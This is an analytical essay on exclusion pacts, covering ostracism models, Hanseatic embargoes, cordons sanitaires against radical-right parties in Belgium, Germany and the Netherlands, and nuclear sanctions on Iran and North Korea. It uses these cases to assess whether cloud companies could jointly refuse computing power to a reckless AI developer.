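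Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, offer another explanation of how a group can carry out a threat that hurts it. They imagine a tribe that hunts together and catches more meat per person when it has more hunters. If one man refuses to hunt, the others would be better off persuading him to join in the next day than driving him away. The tribe solves this by expelling anyone who doesn't cooperate, then anyone who didn't vote for that expulsion, and so on. Members vote to expel because the whole tribe shares the loss of a hunter, while anyone who shirks the vote faces expulsion himself.

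The threat of expulsion works even if everybody knows when the game will end. Nobody cooperates in the last round, because no punishment can follow. A smaller group is then no worse than a large one, so the members lose nothing by expelling anyone who misbehaved in the second-to-last round. Knowing this, everyone behaves in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to each round before it.

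This reasoning fails if expelling somebody directly costs members anything, because in the last round they are only just willing to do it. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen show that "a little morality", meaning a slight satisfaction in punishing wrongdoers, can make up for a small cost. That satisfaction would have to be much stronger to make up for losing a large customer.

They also warn that the same threats can enforce bad rules. In one example, six players would earn 200 each if they ignored a harmful custom, but fear of expulsion keeps them following it in the first of two rounds, and they earn 125 each. They add that competing businesses profit when a rival disappears, so the difficulty is stopping them from expelling one that has done nothing wrong.

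For frontier developers, excluding a reckless rival would be a bit like expelling a free rider from a shared pool, since the others could divide its customers among themselves. Such a pact might well hold, but its members would also have a reason to call a harmless competitor reckless. A cloud company that turns away a reckless developer, by contrast, loses a paying customer and gains only its share of a safer world, which it would also get if the other cloud companies refused instead.

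### The merchants who embargoed Bruges

In a 1994 article, the economists Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued that medieval merchant guilds solved this second problem. Greif's later account, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, describes the model and the history. The pact's members were merchants, and its target was the ruler of a trading town, from whom they could withhold their trade and the taxes they paid on it.

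A ruler who had promised to protect foreign merchants was tempted, once they arrived, to save the cost of protecting them or to take their goods. When only a few merchants visited a town, one of them could deter this by threatening not to return. As trade grew, each additional merchant added less to the ruler's tax revenue. At the most efficient volume of trade, losing one made almost no difference, so the ruler could safely cheat a few. Even if a cheated merchant's friends also stayed away, the loss was negligible. Only a threat by all the merchants to leave together could deter the ruler, because losing them all would cost more than cheating gained.

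Such an embargo tends to undermine itself, however. Once most merchants have left, the ruler badly needs those who remain and can offer them unusually good terms. They can trust the offer because a ruler with so little trade would lose too much by cheating them. The guild therefore had to both announce an embargo and punish members who broke it.

Guilds could do this because membership was valuable. A local guild often had exclusive trading rights in its home town, and a merchant who ignored its decisions risked losing them. Under Flemish regulations of 1240, a merchant who defied a guild's decisions could no longer sell, lodge, eat or ship his cloth with the other merchants. Anyone who broke this ostracism was fined five shillings, so failing to punish was itself punished, as in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's tribe.

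Some embargoes worked without a guild. Around 1050 the ruler of Sicily doubled the tariff on the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from North Africa, from 5% to 10%. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and a year later the ruler gave in. German merchants in Bruges had more difficulty without a guild. In 1280 they and most of the other foreign merchants left the town over repeated abuses. After two years Bruges signed a new agreement, which it honored for the well-organized Italians and Spaniards but not for the Germans. The Germans' local organization had no power over merchants who weren't in Bruges at the time, so it couldn't credibly threaten another embargo.

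The German towns found a way to enforce an embargo in 1284, after Norwegians had pillaged a German ship. They stopped exporting grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway, and stationed ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. When merchants from Bremen wouldn't take part, the other towns shut them out of all the German trading offices abroad. Norway suffered a famine and gave in. In 1307 the Germans embargoed Bruges again, this time without the other foreigners, and by 1309 Bruges had agreed to respect their rights, which it did for decades.

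By the time of their next embargo of Bruges, in 1358, the towns had formed a league, the Hansa, which threatened to permanently expel any member that disobeyed. Bruges tried to break the embargo by offering trading privileges to Cologne, which belonged to the Hansa, and to Kampen, which didn't. Cologne refused and Kampen accepted. The threat of expulsion could keep members from defecting but couldn't stop outsiders from taking over their trade. Kampen's trade wasn't enough for Bruges to hold out, and the city came to terms in 1360.

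The embargoes of 1280 and 1307 make a useful comparison because they had the same target and the Germans succeeded with fewer allies the second time. But a lot else may have changed in 27 years, and Greif chose these cases to illustrate a theory.

Other scholars dispute the theory itself. *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) argues that guilds didn't need to punish their own members. It shows that if merchants demand compensation before they return, each one can have a selfish reason to take part in the boycott. The guild would still have to control who could join and tell everyone which towns had cheated. The paper also shows that under a different assumption about what a ruler saves by cheating, individual merchants could have protected themselves without any guild. *Social Capital and Collusion* (Dessi and Ogilvie, 2004) rejects the favorable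 picture of guilds and argues that merchants and rulers colluded to restrict trade and share the profits. Greif agrees that the Hansa later used its power to crush competing merchants.

### A pact of ten cloud companies

Suppose that ten cloud companies agree not to sell to a reckless developer. A company that sells anyway would earn 100 and cause harm of 300, which the ten share equally, so the seller bears only 30. If the others catch the seller, they expel it from the pact, which costs it 90. The table gives a company's expected payoff from breaking the pact.

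| What the company expects | Income from the sale | Extra harm to itself | Expected cost of expulsion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The others hold, 90% chance of being caught | 100 | 30 | 81 | −11 |
| The others hold, 70% chance of being caught | 100 | 30 | 63 | +7 |
| Another member sells anyway, 90% chance of being caught | 100 | 0 | 81 | +19 |

The company loses by selling in the first case, so the pact holds, but it gains in the second, so the pact breaks. Between these two cases, selling becomes worthwhile once the detection rate falls below about 78%. In the third case the harm will happen whatever the company does, so refusing to sell protects nobody. Even certain detection wouldn't stop the company from selling then, because the sale earns 100 and expulsion costs only 90.

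The companies also have to trust each other. At 90% detection, each will sell if it thinks there is more than about a 37% chance that another will. A rumor could therefore break the pact even if every company would rather keep it. A harsher penalty would help. If the penalty for expulsion were 120, a company that expected another to sell would still lose 8 by selling too.

The example leaves out that the developer, like the ruler of Bruges, can offer better terms to anyone who breaks the embargo. In the first case, a premium of 12 would be enough. The example also leaves out harm to people outside the pact. If two-thirds of the harm fell on them, each company's share would be 10 instead of 30, and selling would yield +9 even at 90% detection. If a company outside the pact could serve the developer just as well, refusing would prevent no harm, and the members would be in the third case from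 the start.

Detection depends partly on whether members report each other. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, point out that the victim of a cheat may prefer to cheat too. A cloud company that discovers a competitor's secret sale to an excluded developer could report it or make the developer its own offer.

The example also assumes that the others would carry out an expulsion and that the seller would lose 90 as a result. A German merchant expelled from the Hansa lost trading rights in foreign ports, but a cloud company can do business without belonging to any pact. Unless membership brought it something valuable, such as government contracts reserved for members, the company would lose very little by being expelled.

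## Shutting out radical parties: Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands

Some political parties have agreed never to govern with a particular rival, and have kept to this for decades even when the rival could have helped them into government. Political scientists call this a *cordon sanitaire*, after the lines governments once drew around places with an epidemic. In most of western Europe no party wins a majority alone, so a party without partners stays in opposition.

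The book chapter *Pariah Parties* uses a stricter definition, counting a party as ostracized only if established parties systematically refuse all cooperation with it. An ostracized party still keeps its seats and its right to campaign. Its regular election results let researchers study containment, radicalization and support better than they can in most other exclusion pacts.

### Thirty-five years in opposition

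In 1989 the leaders of the other Flemish parties in Belgium signed an agreement to make no political deals with Vlaams Blok, which wanted an independent Flanders and the removal of many immigrants. The agreement fell apart within weeks, but the parties renewed it after the Blok's breakthrough in the 1991 election. The party changed its name to Vlaams Belang and dropped some of its harshest demands in 2004, after a court found that organizations linked to it had broken the law against racism. The other parties went on excluding it, and after the 2024 elections they again formed both the Flemish and the federal governments without it.

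The pact has contained Vlaams Belang about as well as an exclusion pact can, partly because breaking it would have taken more than one defecting party. In 2024 Vlaams Belang and the N-VA, the large nationalist party closest to it, together won 62 of the 124 seats in the Flemish parliament, one short of a majority, so the N-VA would have needed a third party willing to join them.

The pact was weaker in local politics. After the 2024 local elections, Vlaams Belang joined a coalition with local parties in the small town of Ranst. In Ninove, the party's local list won an outright majority, so it could govern without a coalition partner.

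Keeping a party out of office also doesn't keep its ideas out of government. Across western Europe, established parties have mostly responded to the radical right by adopting stricter positions on immigration. If the members of a pact adopt a policy they objected to, the pact has excluded the party without preventing the policy.

Vlaams Belang's share of the vote in Flemish elections fell from 24% in 2004 to 6% in 2014, then rose to 23% in 2024. The same exclusion pact was in force throughout, so it can't by itself explain either the fall or the recovery.

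### Whether outcasts become more extreme

A party that expects to govern has to reassure possible partners, which gives its moderates an argument against its hardliners. Exclusion removes that argument. In 2007 two Dutch political scientists tested whether exclusion affects how extreme a party is, using ten anti-immigration parties at several points in time. They relied mainly on where voters placed each party on a left-right scale. The parties that others had been willing to work with became more moderate, while the excluded parties stayed extreme. Expert ratings from 1994 and 1999 gave a similar result, with a gap of about one point between the two groups.

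This is weaker than evidence of radicalization, since the excluded parties failed to moderate but didn't become more extreme. The measure is also a problem because voters and experts may judge a party partly by the parties it works with. A party can therefore look more moderate after joining a government even if its program hasn't changed.

Akkerman and Rooduijn's *Pariahs or partners?* (2015) looked instead at radical right parties' positions on immigration and integration. The ostracized parties hadn't changed much, as expected from the earlier study. But the parties that weren't ostracized hadn't become more moderate either, and after 2000 they were just as radical.

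Both results could be correct. A party can soften its general image, or its economic policy, while keeping a hard line on immigration. Some parties that moderated in the 1990s may also have hardened again later, so the period studied matters. Akkerman and Rooduijn's measure is more useful to a pact's members because it covers the policies that those members object to. On that measure, neither exclusion nor cooperation seems to have changed the targeted parties much.

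The selection effect makes both comparisons hard to interpret. *Parties beyond the pale* (Van Spanje, 2010) examined why other parties shunned only some of 31 western European anti-immigration parties, and found that size and ideology were major factors. Established parties tended to exclude a party when they didn't need it anyway, and more so when they could plausibly describe its ideas as unacceptable.

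Suppose excluded parties start at 9 on a ten-point scale of extremism and accepted parties start at 7. If no party moves, a researcher who compares the groups a decade later will find a two-point gap that exclusion did not cause. Measuring how far each party has moved removes this error, but cause and effect may still be reversed. A party that has already decided to soften its program is a more attractive partner, so its moderation may be why the others accepted it.

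Van Spanje's finding about size should worry anyone planning a pact, because it means that parties most often exclude a rival when they have the least to lose by doing so. The pressure to end the exclusion rises as the rival grows. Far-right parties belonged to roughly one in 20 European coalition governments when the Flemish cordon began, and to about one in four by the early 2020s.

### Whether exclusion wins or loses votes

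An excluded party could lose votes, because supporters who want new laws may prefer a party that can pass them. It could also gain votes from people who vote in protest and like seeing the established parties unite against the party they chose.

Van Spanje and Van der Brug (2009), in *Being Intolerant of the Intolerant*, combined surveys of voters and experts to estimate the effect of exclusion on votes for 11 parties. Vlaams Blok gained votes from its exclusion. If other parties had excluded them, Italy's Northern League would have gained votes and the Danish Progress Party would have lost votes. Exclusion made hardly any difference to the other eight.

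The effect depended partly on how hard it was to enter parliament and how much influence an opposition party stood to lose there. Danish opposition parties often help write laws, so a boycott would have deprived the Progress Party of influence that its voters presumably valued.

Van Spanje and Weber (2019), in *Does ostracism affect party support?*, also found that election results varied widely among ostracized parties. According to a summary by the City University of New York, exclusion reduces a party's vote if like-minded voters believe that its joining a coalition would advance their goals. Exclusion would presumably hurt a party less if its voters mainly want to protest.

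A more specific claim is that established parties can shrink a rival by both excluding it and copying its main policy, because voters who care about that policy can then get it from a party able to govern. Van Spanje and de Graaf (2018), in *How established parties reduce other parties' electoral support*, tested this on 296 election results of 28 western European parties between 1944 and 2011. Copying a party's policy reduced that party's vote only if its largest established competitor also ruled out all cooperation with it. *The Parroting the Pariah Effect* adds survey and experimental evidence that the lost voters are the ones who care about policy.

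*Controlling the Electoral Marketplace*, the book these chapters belong to, counts 39 occasions on which established parties both copied and excluded a rival. The rival lost at least a quarter of its vote share in 21 of them. One of these rivals was Vlaams Belang in 2010, but the N-VA became the largest party in Flanders that year by offering nationalism without Vlaams Belang's stigma. Another was the West German Communist Party in 1953, but that election came less than three months after Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in East Germany. Established parties are also likely to react to a rival just after an unusually good result, when its vote would probably have fallen anyway.

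A later comparison of 108 elections between 1976 and 2017 found no sign that copying reduced the radical right's vote, with or without a cordon. Surveys of individual voters suggested that copying combined with exclusion led more of them to vote for the radical right. These findings may differ from the earlier research partly because 15 of the 28 parties in that research were Communist and many of its elections took place during the Cold War. The later comparison is a better guide to today's radical right, so the case for combining copying with exclusion looks weak.

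Excluding a party seems to affect how much other parties' supporters dislike it. Russo and Schulze Brock (2024), in *Mainstream partisans' affective response to (non) cooperation with populist radical right parties*, used surveys from 13 western European countries between 1996 and 2019. Supporters of other parties rated the radical right from 0 to 10 (strong liking). After adjusting for differences between voters and between parties, the average rating was 1.71 under a cordon and 2.41 without one. Among supporters of parties that could form a coalition with the radical right, the rating was 2.91 when the radical right was in opposition and 3.71 when it cooperated with the government.

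Comparisons between countries can't rule out that the excluded parties were more objectionable to begin with. Russo and Schulze Brock therefore also followed the same Dutch voters from 2007 to 2014. The voters' opinion of Geert Wilders's anti-Islam Party for Freedom (PVV) improved while it was supporting a government and worsened again after the arrangement collapsed. This suggests that cooperation made the party more acceptable, though the effect soon faded. The surveys don't show that exclusion reduces a party's vote, because few of those surveyed were likely to vote for the radical right.

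### Germany's firewall

Germany's established parties call their refusal to cooperate with Alternative for Germany (AfD) the *Brandmauer*, or firewall. Unlike the Belgian agreement, it rests on each party's own public commitment. The AfD began in 2013 as an opponent of the euro and later turned mainly to immigration. It became more radical while the other parties excluded it. But it also gained many new members and replaced its leaders during the refugee crisis of 2015, so exclusion may have contributed little to the change.

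The commitment has been weakest in local government. Schroeder, Ziblatt and Bochert (2025), in *Is the Brandmauer ("firewall") breaking from below?*, analyzed more than 11,000 German district council meetings between mid-2019 and mid-2024. The other parties refused to cooperate with the AfD in about 81% of cases where they could have cooperated. Small parties cooperated most often, followed by the pro-business FDP and the center-right Christian Democrats (CDU). Rural districts in the east had the most cooperation, but on average the east and west didn't differ significantly.

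*Brandmauer* (2025), an earlier study of eastern Germany by the same three researchers, describes this cooperation in more detail. Of 2,348 AfD proposals, 484 won some support from other parties. At least five councilors from outside the AfD backed it in only 244 of those cases, so nearly half involved just a few councilors. Cooperation was rarer on asylum and security and more common on local matters such as transport. The other parties therefore cooperated with the AfD mostly on subjects that had little to do with why they were excluding it. Cooperation wasn't necessarily most common in the districts where the AfD was strongest, which is some evidence against the idea that the party's size alone breaks the firewall.

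In January 2025 the CDU passed a migration motion in the national parliament with the AfD's votes. Schroeder and colleagues describe this as the first time a mainstream party had relied on the AfD to pass a motion there. The motion wasn't binding, and a migration bill failed two days later after some CDU members withheld their votes. In the national election that February, the AfD doubled its share of the vote to 20.8%. The CDU kept up the firewall by forming a coalition with the Social Democrats (SPD). Grieshaber (2026), in *Germany built a 'firewall' so the far-right could never take power again*, calls the coalition unpopular.

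Such coalitions are one way a cordon can help the party it excludes. If the center-left and center-right have to govern together, voters who dislike the government have fewer other parties to vote for, and the excluded party is the most obvious choice.

The firewall still worked when enough people supported it. The AfD reached three runoffs in North Rhine-Westphalia's 2025 local elections, and UnHerd's *The AfD storm has only just begun* (2025) reported that all the other parties united against it in each one. In the eastern state of Thuringia, where the AfD came first in 2024, three other parties formed a government despite their large differences.

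### How the firewall broke in Saxony-Anhalt

On September 6, 2026, the AfD won 43.8% of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt, more than double its share in 2021. The CDU fell from 37.1% to 17.2%. Germany's domestic intelligence agency lists the AfD's branch in the state as right-wing extremist, a label the party rejects.

The AfD won 39 of the 83 seats, three short of a majority. The CDU, the SPD, the Greens and the Left also had 39 between them, so they needed the BSW's five seats for a majority. The BSW, a small party that combines left-wing economics with opposition to immigration, wasn't committed to the firewall. According to Grieshaber, its lead candidate said the day after the election that the party was willing to help an AfD premier into office. The BSW was therefore more likely to backfill than to help keep the AfD out.

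In October the AfD won the post of speaker in Saxony-Anhalt's parliament with the help of votes from outside the party. On December 8 the parliament elected the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund as premier, the first from a far-right party in any German state since the Second World War. He got 41 votes in the first round, one too few to win. In the second he got 44, the CDU's candidate got 25, the Left's got nine and five members abstained, according to Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026).

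At least five of Siegmund's votes came from outside his party, but the ballot was secret, so it is unclear who cast them. Inquisitr's *AfD's Ulrich Siegmund wins Saxony-Anhalt premiership with 44 votes* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that the five BSW members abstained, which would mean that five members of the firewall parties voted for him. The numbers fit equally well if the BSW members voted for him and five members of the firewall parties abstained. Either way, at least five of the firewall parties' 39 members supported neither of his opponents.

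The CDU had tried to prevent this. Its general secretary said before the vote that anyone who backed the AfD's candidate would have "no place in our party". But the ballot was secret, so the CDU couldn't tell whom to expel, which made the threat nearly useless. The chance of catching a defector was close to zero, and in the example of the ten cloud companies, the pact failed once that chance fell below about 78%.

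The firewall parties also failed to agree on an alternative. The CDU named its candidate only the day before the vote. The Left had said it would back her in the second round but ran its own candidate again. Siegmund had an outright majority, so this didn't decide the result, but it can't have encouraged waverers to vote against him.

In Thuringia in 2020, an FDP politician became premier with the AfD's votes, also in a secret ballot, but announced his resignation the next day under pressure from his own party and the CDU. He depended on the parties enforcing the firewall. Siegmund doesn't, so they can't remove him that way.

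The other parties can still partly contain Siegmund's government by refusing to support its laws, since it has no majority of its own. Votes on legislation are usually open, so a defector would be easier to identify. But Inquisitr reports that the BSW has agreed to work with the AfD on matters where their positions match, and its five seats would be enough to pass laws. According to RTL Today's *Saxony-Anhalt* (2026), Siegmund's plans include more deportations and a history curriculum that spends less time on the Nazi era. A state government can do a good deal about both through its ministries, without new laws.

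### The Dutch party that got in

Other Dutch parties have alternately worked with the PVV and shunned it. In 2010 the PVV agreed to support a minority government of two center-right parties, the VVD and the CDA, without joining it. Wilders withdrew that support in 2012 in a dispute over budget cuts. The VVD later refused to govern with the PVV, but its new leader dropped that policy before the 2023 election.

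| Election | The VVD's attitude to the PVV beforehand | PVV seats (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Ignored it, like the other parties | 9 |
| 2010 | Hadn't ruled it out | 24 |
| 2012 | Cooperation had just collapsed | 15 |
| 2017 | Refused to govern with it | 20 |
| 2021 | Refused to govern with it | 17 |
| 2023 | Willing to consider it | 37 |
| 2025 | Refused again | 26 |

The PVV did best when voters had reason to think it might govern, which fits Van Spanje and Weber's finding. But the table has only seven elections, and immigration was an unusually important issue in 2023. A center-right leader is also less likely to rule out a coalition with a party that is already doing well.

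After winning the 2023 election, Wilders made concessions to get into government. He withdrew a bill that would have banned mosques and the Quran, and gave up his claim to be prime minister because his partners wouldn't accept him. This is the clearest example of compliance in the three countries, and it came when the other parties offered something in return. Vlaams Belang got no such reward for the changes it made in 2004.

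The PVV entered government in July 2024 with three other parties. Eleven months later Wilders pulled out because they wouldn't agree to his new asylum plan, so the concessions hadn't made him a dependable partner. The PVV lost 11 seats in the next election. A poll by EenVandaag, a Dutch current affairs program, showed it losing more support in August 2026, and by November a polling average listed in *Peilingen van NOS Peilingwijzer* put it at about 19 seats.

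Losses of this kind are common. In *Tegen het establishment of onderdeel van het establishment?* (Against the establishment or part of it?), Van Spanje (2012) used 594 observations of 51 parties in seven countries and found that anti-establishment parties lost more votes from governing than other parties did. The proposed explanation is that these parties lose the purity of their message when they work with the establishment.

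But the voters who left the PVV didn't necessarily become more moderate. Two smaller parties to the right of the VVD, JA21 and Forum for Democracy, were at about 17 and 11 seats in the same polling average. Together with the PVV they had about 47, compared with 41 after the 2023 election, so support for the PVV's kind of politics had not fallen even though the party itself had lost support.

### Why Germany and the Netherlands can't settle it

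The AfD grew while other parties excluded it, and the PVV shrank after other parties accepted it into government. These cases don't establish that exclusion strengthens radical parties or that governing weakens them, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Without the firewall, the AfD might have grown faster with the respectability of office, or split over the compromises that governing requires. The PVV might have lost some of its 37 seats in opposition too.

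Other differences could account for much of the contrast. A Dutch party needs less than 1% of the vote to enter parliament, so disappointed PVV voters had several similar parties to choose from. German parties normally need 5%, and the AfD has no serious rival on the radical right. Its support also varies widely within Germany. In 2026 it took around 20% in a western state that the SPD had governed for more than 35 years, according to the Journal of Democracy. That was less than half its share in Saxony-Anhalt. Rates of local cooperation with the AfD had been similar in the east and west, so the firewall is unlikely to explain the gap.

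Each party's history is slightly better evidence, because the country and the party stay the same. Vlaams Belang's support collapsed and recovered under one continuous pact. The PVV's support rose and fell as other parties' attitude to it changed, but much else in Dutch politics changed too. Overall, there is strong evidence that exclusion keeps parties out of office, at least until they approach a majority, but only weak evidence that it radicalizes them. Its effect on their votes seems to depend on the country and the party.

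### Voters, customers and suppliers

Most differences between AI developers and political parties make a pact against a developer easier to maintain. Voters can reward an excluded party directly, and no other party can stop those votes from becoming seats. The AfD was only three seats short of governing Saxony-Anhalt alone. Customers who sympathize with an excluded developer can buy more subscriptions, but the developer still needs someone to sell it chips or cloud computing. Becoming independent of its suppliers would take years and enormous sums.

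Extra revenue would still help the developer tempt a supplier to defect, as Bruges tried to tempt Cologne. A developer, like a party, also becomes harder to refuse as it grows. A cloud company might turn away a small start-up but find it much harder to give up a customer that fills several data centers. A pact should therefore be easiest to start while the developer is still small, but that is also when it is hardest to show that the developer is dangerous.

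Defection should be easier to detect than it was in Saxony-Anhalt. A large sale of computing power leaves records of contracts, payments and electricity use, although a developer could hide some of this by buying through other companies. Without a right to inspect those records, the members would find defection nearly as hard to detect as the CDU did.

Copying an excluded rival would work only partly for AI developers. Cautious developers could win customers from a reckless one by offering the same useful features with better safeguards. But if customers prefer the reckless developer because it releases models sooner by testing them less, its competitors can't copy that without becoming reckless themselves.

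## Sanctions against states seeking nuclear weapons

Governments refuse to deal with one another far more often than political parties do. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) counts about 600 sanctions programs in force in 2023, up from about 200 ten years earlier. The United States imposed almost half of them. A sanction by one government isn't an exclusion pact, but it shows how targets respond to being cut off. The United Nations sanctions on Iran and North Korea were pacts. They are also more like the proposals for AI than most, because they were meant to stop a state from acquiring a dangerous technology.

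### How the definition of success changes the success rate

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, is the best-known count of sanctions and their results. Its 1990 edition found 40 successes among 115 cases since 1914, or about a third. Hufbauer and his colleagues scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning state achieved its goal, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. A partial result (3) with a substantial contribution from sanctions (3) could therefore count as a success, even if the sanctioning state had also gone to war.

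In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the same 40 successes and accepted only five, which would put the success rate at about 4%. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, he attributed 18 of the others to the direct or indirect use of force, and said that in eight the target never made the concession demanded. Six were trade disputes, which he didn't count as sanctions over political demands, and he thought the last three were too unclear to judge.

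Pape wanted to know whether sanctions could replace war, so he counted them as a success only if no other explanation for the outcome was more plausible. Hufbauer and colleagues wanted to know whether sanctions had helped. If sanctions drain a government's treasury and an invasion then topples the government, Pape would record a failure, while Hufbauer and colleagues might record a success.

The Global Sanctions Database, which Felbermayr and colleagues use, covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. It classifies outcomes mainly by what the sanctioning governments announced, and a government that wants to lift sanctions has a reason to announce that they worked. Of the 455 cases meant to defend human rights, about 40% ended in total or partial success, 5% in a negotiated settlement and 15% in failure. The other 40% are still in force, so about two-thirds of the cases that have ended were at least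 partly successful.

Felbermayr and colleagues also review research that used other datasets. This research found that sanctions succeed about a quarter of the time once imposed, and that targets give way in more than half of cases when threatened sanctions are included.

### The nuclear programs that never started

Once a state had begun a nuclear weapons program, American sanctions stopped it in only three of 22 cases, according to Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) in *ISSF Roundtable XI-9*, a discussion of Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*. But Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that most of the successes are invisible because the programs never started.

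In the late 1970s Congress passed laws requiring the US government to cut off aid to countries that took certain steps toward a bomb. This made the threat of sanctions much more believable. Miller compared countries around the world between 1950 and 2000 and found that, after the laws passed, those that depended more on the United States for trade, aid and military protection were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

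Suppose three governments each value a bomb at 50. The first would lose 100 if the United States cut it off and thinks there is a 70% chance of that. Its expected loss is 70, so it never starts. The second would lose only 20, so it starts and continues under sanctions because the bomb is worth more to it than the loss. The third would lose 100 but wrongly thinks the chance is only 10%, so it starts and gives up when the sanctions arrive. A count of imposed sanctions would leave out the first government because it was never sanctioned.

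Like the third government, South Korea and Taiwan had started programs before Congress acted. South Korea gave in to American pressure in 1976 and dropped its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. Burr documents this pressure from declassified records in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976*. Taiwan gave in at about the same time, but the United States had to intervene again in 1988. Hersman and Peters, in *Nuclear U-Turns*, say that South Korea mainly changed its intentions, while Taiwan mainly gave up capabilities. In the terms used for exclusion pacts, Taiwan's case was closer to containment.

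The timing fits Miller's argument. Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. After 1980, only Iran and Iraq did, and neither depended much on the United States.

Two other changes in the 1970s may also have discouraged states from starting nuclear weapons programs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology began coordinating their export rules a few years later. In the roundtable, Miller replies to Saunders and colleagues that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programs between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty alone wasn't enough. He adds that export rules applied to everyone, so they can't explain why new programs stopped specifically among states aligned with the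 United States.

Miller's reply about the exporters is fairly convincing, but the roundtable also raises the problem of exceptions. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States wanted Pakistan's help and gave it military aid despite its nuclear program. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* reviews American efforts in four countries in the 1970s and concludes that optimism about such pressure is misplaced. Both points concern programs already under way that the United States failed to stop or didn't seriously try to stop, so they are weaker evidence against Miller's claim about deterrence.

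Miller's evidence is of little use for judging whether a coalition can hold together. The threat came mainly from one government, and its allies had no other protector of similar strength. That government could carry out the threat without trusting anyone else to join in.

### Iran before and after the 2015 deal

Iran had little left to lose from American sanctions, because the two countries had cut most of their ties after the 1979 revolution. Broader sanctions hurt it much more. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in 2006, and in 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half.

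The dispute was mostly about enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and nuclear weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90%. Enrichment gets easier as the share rises, so reaching 60% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%.

| Period | Sanctions | Iran's enrichment |
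|---|---|---|
| 2006–2013 | UN sanctions, then wider American and European ones | Grew from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000, with some uranium at 20% |
| 2016–May 2018 | Most nuclear sanctions lifted under the deal | At most 3.67%, with about 5,000 centrifuges enriching |
| May 2018–mid-2019 | The United States reimposed its own | Stayed within the deal's limits |
| Mid-2019–June 2025 | American sanctions continued | Rose to 20% and then 60%, with about 440 kg at 60% by the end |
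| Since June 2025 | UN sanctions returned that September | Israeli and American bombing wrecked the known plants; inspectors can't check what remains |

Sanctions did not stop Iran's nuclear program from growing before 2013, but they probably helped bring Iran to the negotiating table. Under the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. American officials estimated that under the deal Iran would need about a year to make enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. The deal secured partial compliance and contained the program.

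President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although Iran was keeping to it. Other countries had promised Iran the benefits of trade, but their companies mostly left because they feared losing access to the American market. Iran waited a year before exceeding the deal's limits, and in 2021 it also began restricting inspections. By June 2025 it had enough uranium enriched to 60% to make about ten bombs if enriched further.

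The American withdrawal very likely hastened Iran's nuclear program. Iran stayed within the deal's limits while it was getting sanctions relief and exceeded them after the relief ended. But other events contributed. Iran raised its uranium enrichment to 20% after its leading nuclear scientist was assassinated, and to 60% days after sabotage at its main enrichment plant. Defenders of the withdrawal point out that the most important limits would have expired after ten or fifteen years anyway, and that Iran enriched fastest while the United States was enforcing its oil sanctions loosely. Stricter enforcement might have forced a better deal, but Iran was already expanding its program when its oil exports were at their lowest.

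The program's condition since then is hard to judge. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

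A second war began on February 28, 2026, and attacks hit nuclear sites again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at an IAEA meeting in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They also warned that nobody had verified its stockpile of enriched uranium, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). The bombing did more direct damage to the plants than sanctions ever had, but it left the outside world knowing much less about the uranium than under the deal.

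### North Korea

North Korea is a harder case for the view that exclusion works, because almost every country took part. Felbermayr and colleagues count it among the few targets that essentially every other country was sanctioning by 2023. The Security Council repeatedly tightened its sanctions between North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, and its sixth, in 2017.

Miller's theory helps explain this, since North Korea depended on China and hardly on the United States. China accounts for most of North Korea's trade and feared that too much pressure would bring down the North Korean government. China enforced the sanctions more strictly after 2017, and North Korea's recorded exports to China fell by almost 90% in 2018. North Korea paused its nuclear and long-range missile tests but kept its weapons, having already made most of the sacrifices needed to get them.

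The pact has since weakened. Russia had voted for the sanctions but broke them by buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine. In 2024 it also vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored compliance, including Russia's.

An earlier agreement was more successful. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel, reactors and better relations, and the freeze lasted eight years. Miller writes in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that the United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, including sanctions relief. North Korea secretly began enriching uranium, and the United States abandoned the agreement.

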